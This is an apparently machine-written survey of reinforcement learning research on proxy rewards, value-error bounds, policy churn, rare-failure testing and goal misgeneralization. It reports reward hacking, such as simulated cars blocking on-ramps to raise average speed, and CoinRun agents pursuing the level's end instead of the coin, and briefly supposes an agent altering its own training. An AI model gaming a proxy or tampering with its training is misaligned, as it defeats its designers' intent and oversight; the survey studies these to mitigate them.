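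In a contextual bandit, where each episode is one prompt and one answer, a reward error that depends only on the prompt is harmless because it never changes which answer is best. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares fitting rewards directly with fitting the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. Taking differences cancels any term that depends only on the prompt. For a finite set of candidate functions, the paper's error bound for direct fitting contains a term that more data can't remove, while its bound for fitting differences has no such term. With linear functions, either method can be better. In problems with several steps, a reward error that depends only on the state can change the best policy, because actions affect which states come next.

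### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

A uniform limit on reward error rules out many real proxies because they can be very wrong in unusual states. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) instead require a proxy to correlate with the true reward on the states and actions that some base policy visits. The base policy might be typical human driving, or a language model before RLHF. They call it reward hacking when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy.

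One example is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars influence the flow. The true objective is to reduce commute times, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, a higher average speed means shorter commutes. But a policy that optimised the proxy made the autonomous cars block the on-ramps, so that traffic on the highway flowed freely while the cars stuck on the ramps waited indefinitely.

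Let ρ be the correlation, and let d and d₀ be the occupancies of the new policy π and the base policy π₀ over states and actions. Let G and G̃ be the average true and proxy reward under a policy's occupancy, which equal the returns multiplied by 1 − γ. Their standard deviations under the base policy are σ and σ̃. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

[G(π) − G(π₀)]/σ ≥ (1/ρ) × {[G̃(π) − G̃(π₀)]/σ̃ − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)}

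where χ² = Σ (d − d₀)²/d₀ is the chi-squared divergence between the occupancies. Adding 1 to it gives the mean square of the density ratio, a measure of data coverage like those in concentrability coefficients.

The proof rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. Subtracting ρ times the true reward from the proxy then leaves the part that the true reward doesn't explain, which has variance 1 − ρ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from d₀ to d can raise this part's average by at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²), so any proxy gain beyond that must come from an increase in the true reward.

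Suppose ρ = 0.9 and the base policy spends 0.001% of its time at the dock edge, while the new policy spends 1% there and the rest of its time as before. Then χ² is about 10, and the new policy must improve the proxy by more than 1.4 standard deviations before the bound guarantees any true improvement. A policy that spends all its time at the edge would need to improve the proxy by about 138 standard deviations. If the new policy takes an action in a state where the base policy never takes it, χ² is infinite and the theorem doesn't apply.

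A policy that maximises the bound can't be reward hacking, because the bound is 0 for the base policy, so its maximum is at least 0. But the policy might not improve on the base policy. For any correlation below 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which some policy is better than the base policy under both rewards, but the bound never rises above 0.

### Why occupancy constrains more than single actions

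The KL penalty in RLHF compares the actions two policies take in each state, while the chi-squared penalty compares how often they reach each state and take each action there. Small differences in action probabilities can add up over time. Suppose the base policy has a 1% chance of making an irreversible move at each step, and a new policy has a 2% chance. At γ = 0.99, the share of discounted time spent after the move rises from 50% to 66%, although the KL divergence between their action distributions at each step is only 0.004.

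When the chances are 1 − γ and 2(1 − γ), this divergence goes to zero as γ approaches 1, while the shares of time approach 1/2 and 2/3. Laidlaw and colleagues use a problem of this kind to prove that no penalty from a broad family of action divergences, including KL and chi-squared, can guarantee an improvement in true reward, whatever its weight. For each such penalty, there is a problem in which a policy improves the penalised proxy but has a lower true return than the base policy.

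An occupancy constraint also limits how often a policy visits a rare state. If χ² is at most 1, a state that makes up 0.001% of the base policy's occupancy can make up at most about 0.3% of the new policy's. That is still more than 300 times as much, and the constraint allows it regardless of what happens in that state.

For a chatbot that gives one answer per prompt, the two approaches are equivalent because the answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for language-model agents that use tools or act over many turns.

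Their algorithm, ORPO, measures occupancy by training a second network to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's. They tested ORPO in four environments. For RLHF, they tested a chi-squared penalty on actions, which is equivalent to one on occupancy in that setting. The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds, and higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Training on the true reward |
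|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The policies trained without a penalty all did much worse than the base policy. In the insulin task, where the proxy rewards cheap treatment, the action penalty didn't help because slightly smaller doses over many steps led to very different glucose levels. The occupancy penalty improved on the base policy in every task. But Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the strength of each penalty, which a designer with only a proxy couldn't do.

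### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy against the worst true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. If m is the proxy's improvement in standard deviations, the worst possible change in true reward is

ρm − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − m²)

also in standard deviations. For ρ = 0.9, χ² = 10 and m = 2, this guarantees an improvement of 0.73, against 0.69 from the bound of Laidlaw and colleagues. The two bounds are positive under exactly the same condition, m > √((1 − ρ²)χ²), so the new one doesn't enlarge the set of policies known to beat the base policy. It does change which of them training prefers.

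Liu and colleagues compared the methods in the same five environments. A worst case of 0 means doing as well as the base policy.

| Environment | True reward, base policy | True reward, ORPO | True reward, robust method | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, robust method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5.3 million | −63 |
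| Insulin dosing | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| RLHF | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |
| Tomato watering | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |

The robust method had a better worst case than ORPO in all five environments, but a lower true reward in three of them. ORPO did slightly worse than the base policy in the pandemic task, which counts as reward hacking. Every worst case in the table is below 0, so for the assumed correlations neither bound guarantees that these policies beat the base policy, although most of them did.

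The robust method's performance depends heavily on the correlation it assumes. In the tomato task, its true reward was 8.24 with an assumed correlation of 0.4, but only 0.13 with 0.1 and 0.37 with 0.9.

The worst cases also leave out trajectories with states and actions that the base policy never visits, because no correlation limits how low the true reward could be there. In traffic, training the network that estimates occupancy for longer halved the time ORPO spent in these states and actions. In the pandemic and insulin tasks, the network identified no unvisited states and actions, and Liu and colleagues suspect that it can't detect rare events.

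### Good policies from wrong rewards

A badly wrong reward doesn't always produce a bad policy. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents on fixed datasets. Many of the agents learned from rewards that were all zero, drawn at random, or the true rewards with their signs reversed. In a task where a one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling, many policies trained on these wrong rewards did better than the policy that had collected the data, and some did better than policies trained on the true reward.

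Li and colleagues explain this by two conditions. The first is pessimism, meaning that many algorithms for fixed datasets assign low values to actions that lead outside the data. They therefore in effect maximise the given reward subject to staying within the data. The second is a positive bias in the data, meaning that policies that stay within the data and do well by the wrong reward also do well by the true one. In the hopping data, a fall ends the recording, so only a robot that stays upright can remain within the data for long.

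If both conditions hold, the learned policy provably has a small return gap under the true reward and rarely leaves the data. The guarantee also requires the data to include every state and action that an optimal policy visits.

The effect disappeared when the data didn't have this bias. In a running task where every recording lasted 1,000 steps regardless of quality, policies trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. Data from many different policies also made the algorithms more sensitive to the reward, because there were more ways to stay within the data. In Fluri and colleagues' setting, broad coverage makes a reward model safer, because policies can adopt any behaviour the reward model scores highly and the reward therefore has to be correct everywhere. A pessimistic policy needs a correct reward only to choose among the behaviours in the data.

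Pessimism also gives a safety guarantee that doesn't depend on the reward. If the data contain only safe states and some policy can stay among them, the learned policy visits only safe states with high probability. Li and colleagues tested this by deleting every transition with a safety cost from a benchmark and then running ordinary algorithms. These performed comparably to the best specialised methods, and safety costs were generally low except in one family of tasks.

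Someone still has to identify the unsafe transitions. The formal guarantee also gives less weight to later steps, so, like a small return gap, it doesn't rule out a policy reaching states outside the data late in every episode. Pessimism can keep the robot from driving into a state missing from its data. But if the dock's barrier breaks while the robot is beside it, the robot ends up in such a state without having caused it, and the theorem doesn't limit what the robot does next.

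## Experiments that compare value error, return and behaviour

Several research groups have measured how closely value error, Bellman residual and return move together in practice, which a bound on the loss does not determine. They used either problems small enough to solve exactly or standard benchmarks. Other groups have checked whether policies with the same return act alike.

### Minimising the residual or maximising the return

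Geist, Piot and Pietquin (2016), in *Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?*, compared two ways of training a policy on 100 randomly generated MDPs. Each had 30 states and four actions, every action led to one of two randomly chosen next states, and only a tenth of the states gave any reward. The discount factor was 0.99. One method adjusted the policy π to maximise its average value, and the other to minimise the average residual TV^π − V^π, which is the gain from taking the best action once and then going back to π.

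On paper, the residual looks like a good target. If Kakade and Langford's performance difference lemma follows the optimal policy instead of π, it gives

Δ ≤ Σ u*(s) [TV^π(s) − V^π(s)]

where u*(s) is the expected discounted number of visits the optimal policy makes to s. If the optimal policy's share of time in any state is at most C times that state's share of the data, the return gap is at most C/(1 − γ) times the average residual over the data. The only bound that Geist and colleagues knew for maximising the value directly contains the same C and a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², though its error term is so different that the two are hard to compare.

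In the experiments, maximising the value directly did better than minimising the residual. When both methods weighted all states equally, minimising the residual reduced the loss, but by less. Direct maximisation often reduced the loss while the residual rose.

Geist and colleagues then measured the loss from a single starting state and varied the training distribution. They began with the distribution of states that the optimal policy visits (C = 1) and shifted it towards the starting state alone, which raised C to as much as 25. Direct maximisation worked equally well throughout. The residual method matched direct maximisation only at C = 1, and it deteriorated as C grew until it no longer improved on the initial policy.

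A task with two steps and no discounting illustrates the problem. The policy earns 1 if it goes right twice and nothing otherwise. It goes right with probability p₀ at the start and p₁ in the second state, so its value is p₀p₁. Always going right at the start would raise this to p₁, so the residual there is p₁(1 − p₀). The residual in the second state is 1 − p₁. If the data contain only the start, training can reduce the residual there to zero by setting p₁ to zero, and the policy then earns nothing. If the data cover both states equally, as the optimal policy does, the two residuals add up to 1 − p₀p₁, which is the return gap.

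The test problems were tiny, and Geist and colleagues computed every gradient exactly from the known model. Random transitions probably also favour direct maximisation, because they carry almost any policy through most of the 30 states. Direct maximisation stalls for a long time in Kakade and Langford's example, where the policy rarely reaches one of the two states.

### Small residuals with large value errors

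Geist and colleagues used the exact values of each policy. In practice, a learner has only estimates, and it often judges them by their residual. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, examined how much a small residual reveals about the value error when the policy is fixed. If both errors keep their signs, the two are related by

δ(s,a) = ε(s,a) − γ E[ε(s′,a′)]

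so value errors of the same sign in successive states largely cancel. At γ = 0.99, an estimate that is 100 too high everywhere has a residual of 1. An estimate that is wrong by only 1, with a random sign in each state, also has an average residual of about 1. In general, an average residual of 1 over the states and actions the policy visits is compatible with an average value error anywhere between about 0.5 and 100.

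When transitions are missing from the data, the value error has no upper limit. Suppose the data contain only one transition, from state 1 to state 2 with zero reward. If all true values are zero, estimates of 100 for state 1 and about 101 for state 2 are badly wrong, but the residual on the data is zero.

To see whether this happens with neural networks, Fujimoto and colleagues estimated the value of trained policies for five simulated robots, using data from either the policy itself or noisier versions of it. They compared direct minimisation of the squared residual with fitted Q-evaluation, which is fitted Q-iteration with the policy's next action in place of the maximum. The table gives results for two of the robots, with the value error as a percentage of the average true value. The noise level is both the probability of a random action and the size of the noise added to the other actions.

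| Robot | Noise in the data | Squared residual, direct minimisation | Value error, direct minimisation | Squared residual, fitted Q-evaluation | Value error, fitted Q-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | None | 0.96 | 3% | 39 | 3% |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 2.02 | 36% | 1,376 | 13% |
| HalfCheetah | 0.5 | 0.09 | 50% | 144 | 25% |
| Humanoid | None | 1.11 | 6% | 46 | 2% |
| Humanoid | 0.1 | 0.53 | 69% | 138 | 3% |
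| Humanoid | 0.5 | 0.07 | 63% | 484 | 10% |

In the last row, direct minimisation has a squared residual about 7,000 times smaller than that of fitted Q-evaluation, but a value error six times larger. Fitted Q-evaluation had the smaller value error on every noisy dataset for all five robots.

Fujimoto and colleagues attribute the difference to what each method can change. Direct minimisation can lower the residual by changing the estimate for the next state, even if that makes the estimate less accurate. Fitted Q-evaluation holds that estimate fixed during each round of training, so it relies on the network's estimates for actions missing from the data. A round reduces the largest error on the data if γ times the largest error in the targets is smaller than the current largest error.

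These results are consistent with the uniform residual bounds, which depend on the largest residual over all states and actions, including those missing from the data. The residual can still be useful for tracking a single method, since on data from the policy itself it correlated strongly with the value error among estimates from the same method. But comparing two methods by their residuals can rank them in the wrong order.

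The experiments covered only deterministic tasks and fixed policies. They related δ to ε but didn't measure how much return a new policy would lose by acting greedily on the estimates.

### Large value errors without any loss

An estimate can be far from Q* and still give an optimal policy. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) computed the exact Q-function of a completely random policy for each of 155 benchmark problems. Acting greedily on this function was optimal in 104 of them.

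One of their examples shows how this is possible. Exactly one sequence of ten actions earns a reward of 1, and each step offers four actions. A random policy finishes the sequence with probability 1/4⁹, or about 0.000004, after the right first action and with probability zero after any other. The true value of the right action is 1, so the value error is nearly as large as the largest possible return, and the bound for greedy policies guarantees nothing. Yet the random policy's values rank the right action first at every step. Learning this ranking is hard because detecting a difference of 0.000004 takes a huge number of random episodes.

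The study was designed mainly to test sample-complexity bounds, which limit how many steps of experience an algorithm needs to find an optimal policy. Error-propagation bounds instead take the errors as given and limit the resulting loss, so the study doesn't test whether their factors, such as 1/(1 − γ)², are realistic.

Laidlaw and colleagues built exact models of 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the generated games in Procgen, and 33 grid worlds, some in shortened versions. The number of states ranged from tens to tens of millions, and episodes lasted 10 to 200 steps. On each problem they trained DQN and proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts a policy's action probabilities directly and limits the size of each change. Within five million steps, PPO found an optimal policy in 95 problems and DQN in 117. The table compares these results with five bounds. In the last row, the predictor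 is the number of steps the other algorithm needed.

| What the bound depends on | Rank correlation, PPO | Rank correlation, DQN | Typical factor between bound and result, PPO | Correct predictions of success, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of possible action sequences | 0.24 | 0.15 | 72 billion | 63% |
| Time for random actions to try everything | 0.35 | 0.27 | 6.3 million | 72% |
| Steps of planning needed if later rewards are ignored | 0.69 | 0.58 | 110,000 | 75% |
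| States × actions × episode length | 0.26 | 0.31 | 20 | 67% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31 | 86% |
| The other algorithm's result | 0.77 | 0.77 | 2.3 | 85% |

Always predicting success for PPO would be right 61% of the time, so the worst-case bound in the first row adds almost nothing.

The effective horizon is defined using a planning method. At each step, the method tries every sequence of k actions m times, each time following it with random actions until the episode ends. It then commits to the first action of the sequence with the highest average return. With A actions and episodes of T steps, this takes T²Aᵏm steps of experience in total, which equals T²A^H for H = k + log_A m. The effective horizon is the smallest H for which the method finds an optimal policy at least half the time.

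For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, H is at most 10.2. This gives a bound of about 180 million steps, compared with a worst-case bound of about 10²⁵. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million steps, so even the smaller bound is more than 100 times what either algorithm needed.

Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues followed up in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) by adding a 25% chance at each step that the previous action repeats. Acting greedily on the random policy's Q-function still achieved at least 95% of the optimal return in more than half of the problems. They also tested an algorithm that estimates this Q-function with a neural network and then improves it with at most a few rounds of fitted Q-iteration, so errors have little chance to build up. It succeeded in 85% of the problems that both PPO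 and DQN solved, and in none of those where both failed.

The original study covers only deterministic problems with a limited set of actions, and the effective horizon is hard to calculate without a complete model. The study also leaves out generalisation, the ability to carry over what works in one state to similar ones.

Each deterministic problem in this study has one starting state, so a policy without randomness visits the same states in every episode, at most 200 of them. It can therefore succeed, with a return gap of exactly zero, regardless of what it would do in the millions of other states.

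### Policies that change while the score stays the same

The greedy action can keep changing even in states a trained agent has visited, an effect called policy churn. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* measured it in two agents that play Atari games, a variant of DQN and a larger agent with memory. On average, a single training update changed the greedy action in about 9% of the states sampled from stored experience for the first agent and 6% for the second. Late in training, when the score had stopped changing, the action still changed in about 5% of states per update. This happened even in Pong, where the policy was arguably already optimal.

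At 10% per update, an agent that trains for ten million updates changes its greedy action about a million times in each state. The study also asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it takes for the greedy action to change in 10% of states. Their median answer was 1,000, but the measured number is about one. The greedy action changes far less under exact methods. In a small game called Catch, exact value iteration reached an optimal policy after changing the action in only 9% of states in total.

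Most changes were between actions with different effects, and giving the agents redundant buttons hardly affected the rate of change. Small action gaps do contribute to churn, which fell substantially when training used an operator that widens them.

The most likely explanation for churn is that each noisy update to a deep network affects its output in every state. Churn dropped sharply when the researchers froze most of the network and trained only a linear function on top. It continued when they fixed the distribution of the data or trained the network on observed returns, so neither changing data nor changing targets seems to be the main cause.

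The performance difference lemma bounds the average loss from these changes. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the policy has a return gap of at most 1 both before and after an update. If the update changes 5 of the 100 discounted actions in an episode, the new actions lose at most 0.2 each on average. But the measure of churn weights every change equally, so it can't show whether one of them was a serious mistake in a rare state.

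The changes affect what the agents do. DQN normally takes random actions sometimes to discover better ones. The DQN variant trained well in many games without them, because its constantly changing policy already gave it varied experience. When the agent took no random actions and also acted with a copy of the network that updated only every 120,000 frames, performance collapsed in most games.

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, found churn in PPO and two other methods that train a separate policy network. PPO limits how much the action probabilities change on the current batch, but the probabilities can shift further in other states. Tang and Berseth added a penalty for changes in the network's output on a separate batch. This reduced churn and raised the return in most tasks. In a ten-million-step test on a simulated humanoid,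 with networks four times the usual width, the penalty raised PPO's average return from about 3,000 to 4,800.

Their result can be consistent with the finding that churn helps exploration, because agents need only a small part of the churn. In the Atari experiments, acting with a copy refreshed about every 1,000 updates kept most of the benefit. The penalty also reduces churn without stopping it, so enough variety may remain.

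### Searching for different policies with nearly equal return

*Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (2022) deliberately trains a set of policies to be as different as possible while each stays near-optimal, whereas churn produces different policies as a side effect of training. It measures difference by the distance between the policies' occupancies, so two policies count as different only if they spend their time in different states. On simulated bodies, the method found several distinct ways of moving.

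*What are my options?* (Brindise, Hebbar and colleagues, 2025) presents Diverse Near-Optimal Alternatives, a method that offers a human user a choice of routes. It divides a map into corridors and trains a policy for each. If the agent leaves the corridor early during training, the episode ends with no further reward. If it reaches the far end, it earns the optimal value of the state it has reached. In use, the agent switches to the optimal policy whenever it leaves the corridor or reaches the end. This combined policy is therefore worth at least as much as its training value, and the method keeps a route if its training value is a large enough share of the optimum.

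They tested this on only one small map, a frozen lake of 10 by 10 squares, where the agent slips sideways on a tenth of its moves and a fall into a hole ends the attempt with no reward. Requiring 99% of the optimal value left one route. Requiring 90% allowed a second, on which the agent takes different actions in some states and heads more often towards the bottom left. In 500 trials of each route, the agent safely reached the end of the first 48.6% of the time and the end of the second 72.6% of the time. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the second route ends well before the goal.

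Brindise and colleagues also point out that a high expected return doesn't show how often a route succeeds, since a policy might rarely reach the end but earn a great deal when it does. They derive a separate lower limit on the success rate. If there is no reward inside the corridor and its end is at least n steps away, a policy that succeeds with probability q is worth at most qγⁿ times the largest value at the end. Dividing the policy's value by γⁿ times that largest value therefore gives a lower limit on q. The limits for the two routes were 34.1% and 26.2%.

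### Equal averages with different risks

The same problem affects any comparison of average returns. If the optimal return is 100 in every episode, a policy that always earns 90 has an average return gap of 10. So does a policy that earns 100 in nine episodes out of ten and nothing in the tenth, but only this second policy ever fails completely.

Policies with similar scores can also differ in how well they tolerate small changes to their parameters. In 2023, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues studied return landscapes, which show how the return varies with those parameters, for tasks with continuous actions. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) compared policies that all solved their tasks. For each policy, it made 64 randomly altered copies and measured how large the changes had to be before half of the copies failed. Policies trained with evolution strategies, which learn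 from many randomly altered copies of a policy, tolerated changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as PPO policies did, depending on the definition of failure. The test didn't change the policies' surroundings, so it doesn't show how they would behave in unfamiliar states.

*Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (2026) compared the actions of PPO variants trained on two simulated bodies whose motor commands have upper and lower limits. Some variants mostly used commands near the limits, while others used more moderate ones. The variant with the most moderate commands had the highest return on one task but not on the other, so picking the variant with the highest return on each task would lead to different styles of control. On one of the tasks, several policies had much lower returns when they took a fixed action in each state instead of sampling one at random. A return measured with sampled actions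 therefore doesn't necessarily apply when the policy is used without sampling.

### Whether the theorems apply to deep reinforcement learning

Some alignment researchers doubt that theorems about optimal policies reveal much about agents trained with methods like PPO. Classical convergence theorems require the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often, with a suitable schedule of learning rates. A robot that tried everything would soon destroy itself, and a language model in training will never produce every possible sequence of words even once. An agent that could change its own training might even set its learning rate to zero. On this view, the fact that a trained network reliably collects reward in one place does not show that it would maximise reward elsewhere.

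Defenders reply that the theorems describe idealised versions of algorithms that work. They say nobody would use these methods if an agent trained with a reward in one place usually ended up somewhere else. They also argue that a simple training method can produce a network that plans ahead to obtain reward, so you can't tell what the agent pursues from the training method alone.

In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, PPO reached an exactly optimal return in 95 problems after at most five million steps, without anything like infinitely many visits to every state. This supports the defenders on one point. But the return was optimal only from the usual starting state, and the sceptics are mainly concerned about other situations.

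Much of the disagreement is about convergence, and the theorems about approximate values make different assumptions.

| Result | What it requires | Does it cover a policy trained with PPO? |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence theorems | Endless visits to every state and action | No |
| Bound for greedy policies | A limit on value error in every state, and greedy actions | Not directly, since PPO doesn't choose actions greedily from a value function |
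| Bounds for fitted Q-iteration | Good data coverage and a small error in every round | No, because PPO is a different algorithm |
| Policy-search bound quoted by Geist and colleagues | A policy that small changes can't improve much, and a class of policies closed under mixing | Usually not |
| Performance difference lemma | Nothing about training | Yes |

A policy class is closed under mixing if it contains every policy that follows one of its members with some probability and another member otherwise. Many common types of policy don't have this property. It also didn't hold in the experiments of Geist and colleagues, but direct maximisation still worked well there, so a method can work even when a premise doesn't hold.

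DQN acts greedily, so the greedy-policy bound holds at any point in training, but computing the bound requires the largest value error, which is unknown.

The performance difference lemma has a similar limitation, because Δ depends on the unknown optimal value. A measured return can still give an upper limit on Δ. If no policy can earn more than 100 and a PPO policy averages 97, then Δ is at most 3, apart from sampling error. By the lemma, the expected discounted number of actions that each forfeit 50 or more is then at most 0.06 per episode. This limit holds only for episodes whose starting states follow the same distribution as in the measurement.

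## Tests of high-scoring systems in rare and unseen states

An agent can earn a high return in testing and still have failures too rare to show up in the test. It can also do anything in states that the test never reaches. Researchers have looked for both problems in high-scoring agents by searching for rare failures and by changing the environment or the opponent. Since 2025, several groups have also tried to estimate how badly a language model will behave in deployment, using evaluations much smaller than the deployment itself.

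### Failures too rare for random testing

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling, using just under 300,000 episodes. Each episode began in a random standing pose, and any fall counted as a catastrophic failure. After training, the median of the five agents evaluated fell about once in 110,000 episodes. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a failed episode loses at most 100 in discounted return, so falls this rare add at most about 0.0009 to the return gap. An evaluator using the Δ/L limit to guarantee such a low failure rate would have to know Δ to about that precision.

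Random testing takes many episodes for the same reason. If an agent fails with probability p per episode, the probability of no failures in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p takes about 3/p episodes without a failure. The humanoid would need about 330,000 test episodes for a 95% chance of at least one fall, which is more than it had in training. Uesato and colleagues also imagine a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to test for about 300 million miles without an accident to be 95% confident that the car was worth deploying.

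A tester can find failures in far fewer runs by concentrating on situations where the agent is likely to fail. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition. The finished agent fails too rarely to supply examples, so they used data from earlier in its training, when it failed more often. Their search draws many starting conditions, runs the agent only on the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeats this until the agent fails. They tested it on the humanoid and on a simulated car that must drive along random tracks without hitting a wall.

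| Measure | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Typical reduction | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Time to find a failure, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time to find a failure, with the predictor | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
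| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The search figures are medians over five agents. The times exclude training the predictor, which took 5 minutes for driving and 70 minutes for the humanoid. The last two rows show how many episodes are needed for the estimate to fall within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time.

A simpler search, which replays the starting conditions that caused failures in training, took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure on the humanoid. It found none for one agent, which had learned to handle all of those conditions but still failed in others.

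### Keeping the estimate unbiased

An agent fails far more often in tests that concentrate on hard cases than it would in normal use. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each test by the natural probability of its starting condition divided by the probability with which the tester chose it. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed tests divided by the total number of tests.

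Suppose one in 1,000 of the warehouse robot's starting conditions is hard, and the robot fails in 1% of the hard ones and never in the others. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000. A tester who picks a hard condition half the time sees a failure in 0.5% of tests. To recover the true rate, the tester weights each failure by how often hard conditions occur in use divided by how often they occur in testing, which is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. This gives 0.005 × 0.002 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000.

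The estimate is correct on average however the tester chooses the tests, as long as the tester has some chance of choosing each condition in which the agent can fail. A poor predictor therefore makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. Uesato and colleagues prove that the noise is smallest when the tester chooses each condition with probability proportional to its natural probability times the square root of its failure probability. If two conditions are equally common but the robot is four times as likely to fail in the first, the tester should choose the first twice as often.

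An unbiased estimate of the failure rate can still be too low most of the time. If the predictor gives a very low probability to a condition that causes half of all failures, most evaluations will not sample that condition, and their estimates will be about half the true rate. The few that do sample it will give estimates that are much too high. Uesato and colleagues argue that their predictor tends instead to overestimate the probability of failure, because it was trained on data from weaker agents. They also suggest running random tests alongside the search, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

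They then used the method to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid from different points in training. Even after 500,000 episodes, random testing found no failures in 36 of the 50, so it couldn't rank those 36. The version they chose with the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one they would have chosen by random testing.

The predictor works only if the finished agent's failures are related to those of earlier versions. The study also drew all its starting conditions from the training distribution, so it covers rare situations but not new ones.

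### Forgotten catastrophes

An agent that keeps learning can lose its ability to avoid a catastrophe. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues observed this in DQN (*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, 2016). As the agent gets better at avoiding a catastrophic state, that state makes up less and less of the recorded experience. Further training on other states can then change the network's estimates for the catastrophic one, until the greedy policy returns to it. The agent then relearns to avoid the state and later forgets again. This happened even on a toy problem with a one-dimensional state and two actions.

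A large penalty doesn't solve the problem, because the network forgets the penalty once the relevant transitions have left its replay memory. The cause here is a lack of data, unlike in policy churn, where greedy actions change even in states that the agent still visits. A table of values would not have this problem, since updating one entry leaves the others unchanged.

Lipton and colleagues added a second network, the "fear model", which estimates the probability of a catastrophe within a fixed number of steps. A separate memory stores the states that came shortly before each catastrophe and supplies half of every batch used to train the fear model. Their method then subtracts λ times the estimated probability from DQN's targets, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

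They prove that this reduces return only slightly if a good policy rarely needs to be near danger. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is accurate, and an optimal policy spends at most a fraction d of its time in danger states.

1. Under the penalised reward, the original optimal policy loses at most λd per step.
2. The best policy for the penalised reward does at least as well under that reward, and the penalty can only reduce its score.
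3. Its true average reward is therefore at most λd below the optimum.

With d = 1/100,000, λ = 10 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 0.01 out of a possible return of 100. The same comparison shows that this policy spends no more time in danger states than the original optimal policy. If a policy falls short of the optimal penalised reward by B per step, the limit on that time rises from d to d + B/λ. A return gap of 1 corresponds to B = 0.01, so the policy could spend an extra 0.1% of its time in danger states, which is 100 times d.

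On the toy problems, agents with a fear model learned to avoid catastrophes permanently. Lipton and colleagues also tested the method on Atari games, where they counted each lost life as a catastrophe. It raised the score in Seaquest and Asteroids, and reduced the number of catastrophes in Asteroids. But someone has to specify which states are catastrophes, and the agent has to reach some of them before the fear model can learn anything.

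### Levels that differ from training

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used PPO to train agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The game generates new levels automatically, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

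On the training levels, going to the coin and going to the right-hand end earn the same return. Both policies can therefore have a return gap of zero, and testing on those levels cannot tell them apart. Langosco and colleagues call this kind of failure "goal misgeneralization", in which an agent still acts competently in a new environment but seems to pursue something other than the reward. They consider it potentially more dangerous than incompetence because a capable agent can reach much worse states.

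An agent can also hit the coin by accident, so a raw success rate is misleading. *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps and then moved the coin. The agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels, and a simple program that switched at random between three rightward moves got it in 55.5%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned not to die or get stuck.

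Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. If a policy that ignores the coin still hits it in about half of those levels, it misses only about 1% of all coins in training. This small loss of return was enough for training to favour a different policy. In an independent replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) placed the coin at random within the last 20% of each training level, and the agent could then find it anywhere. The remedy is easy to apply, but designers have to know which feature of the environment to vary.

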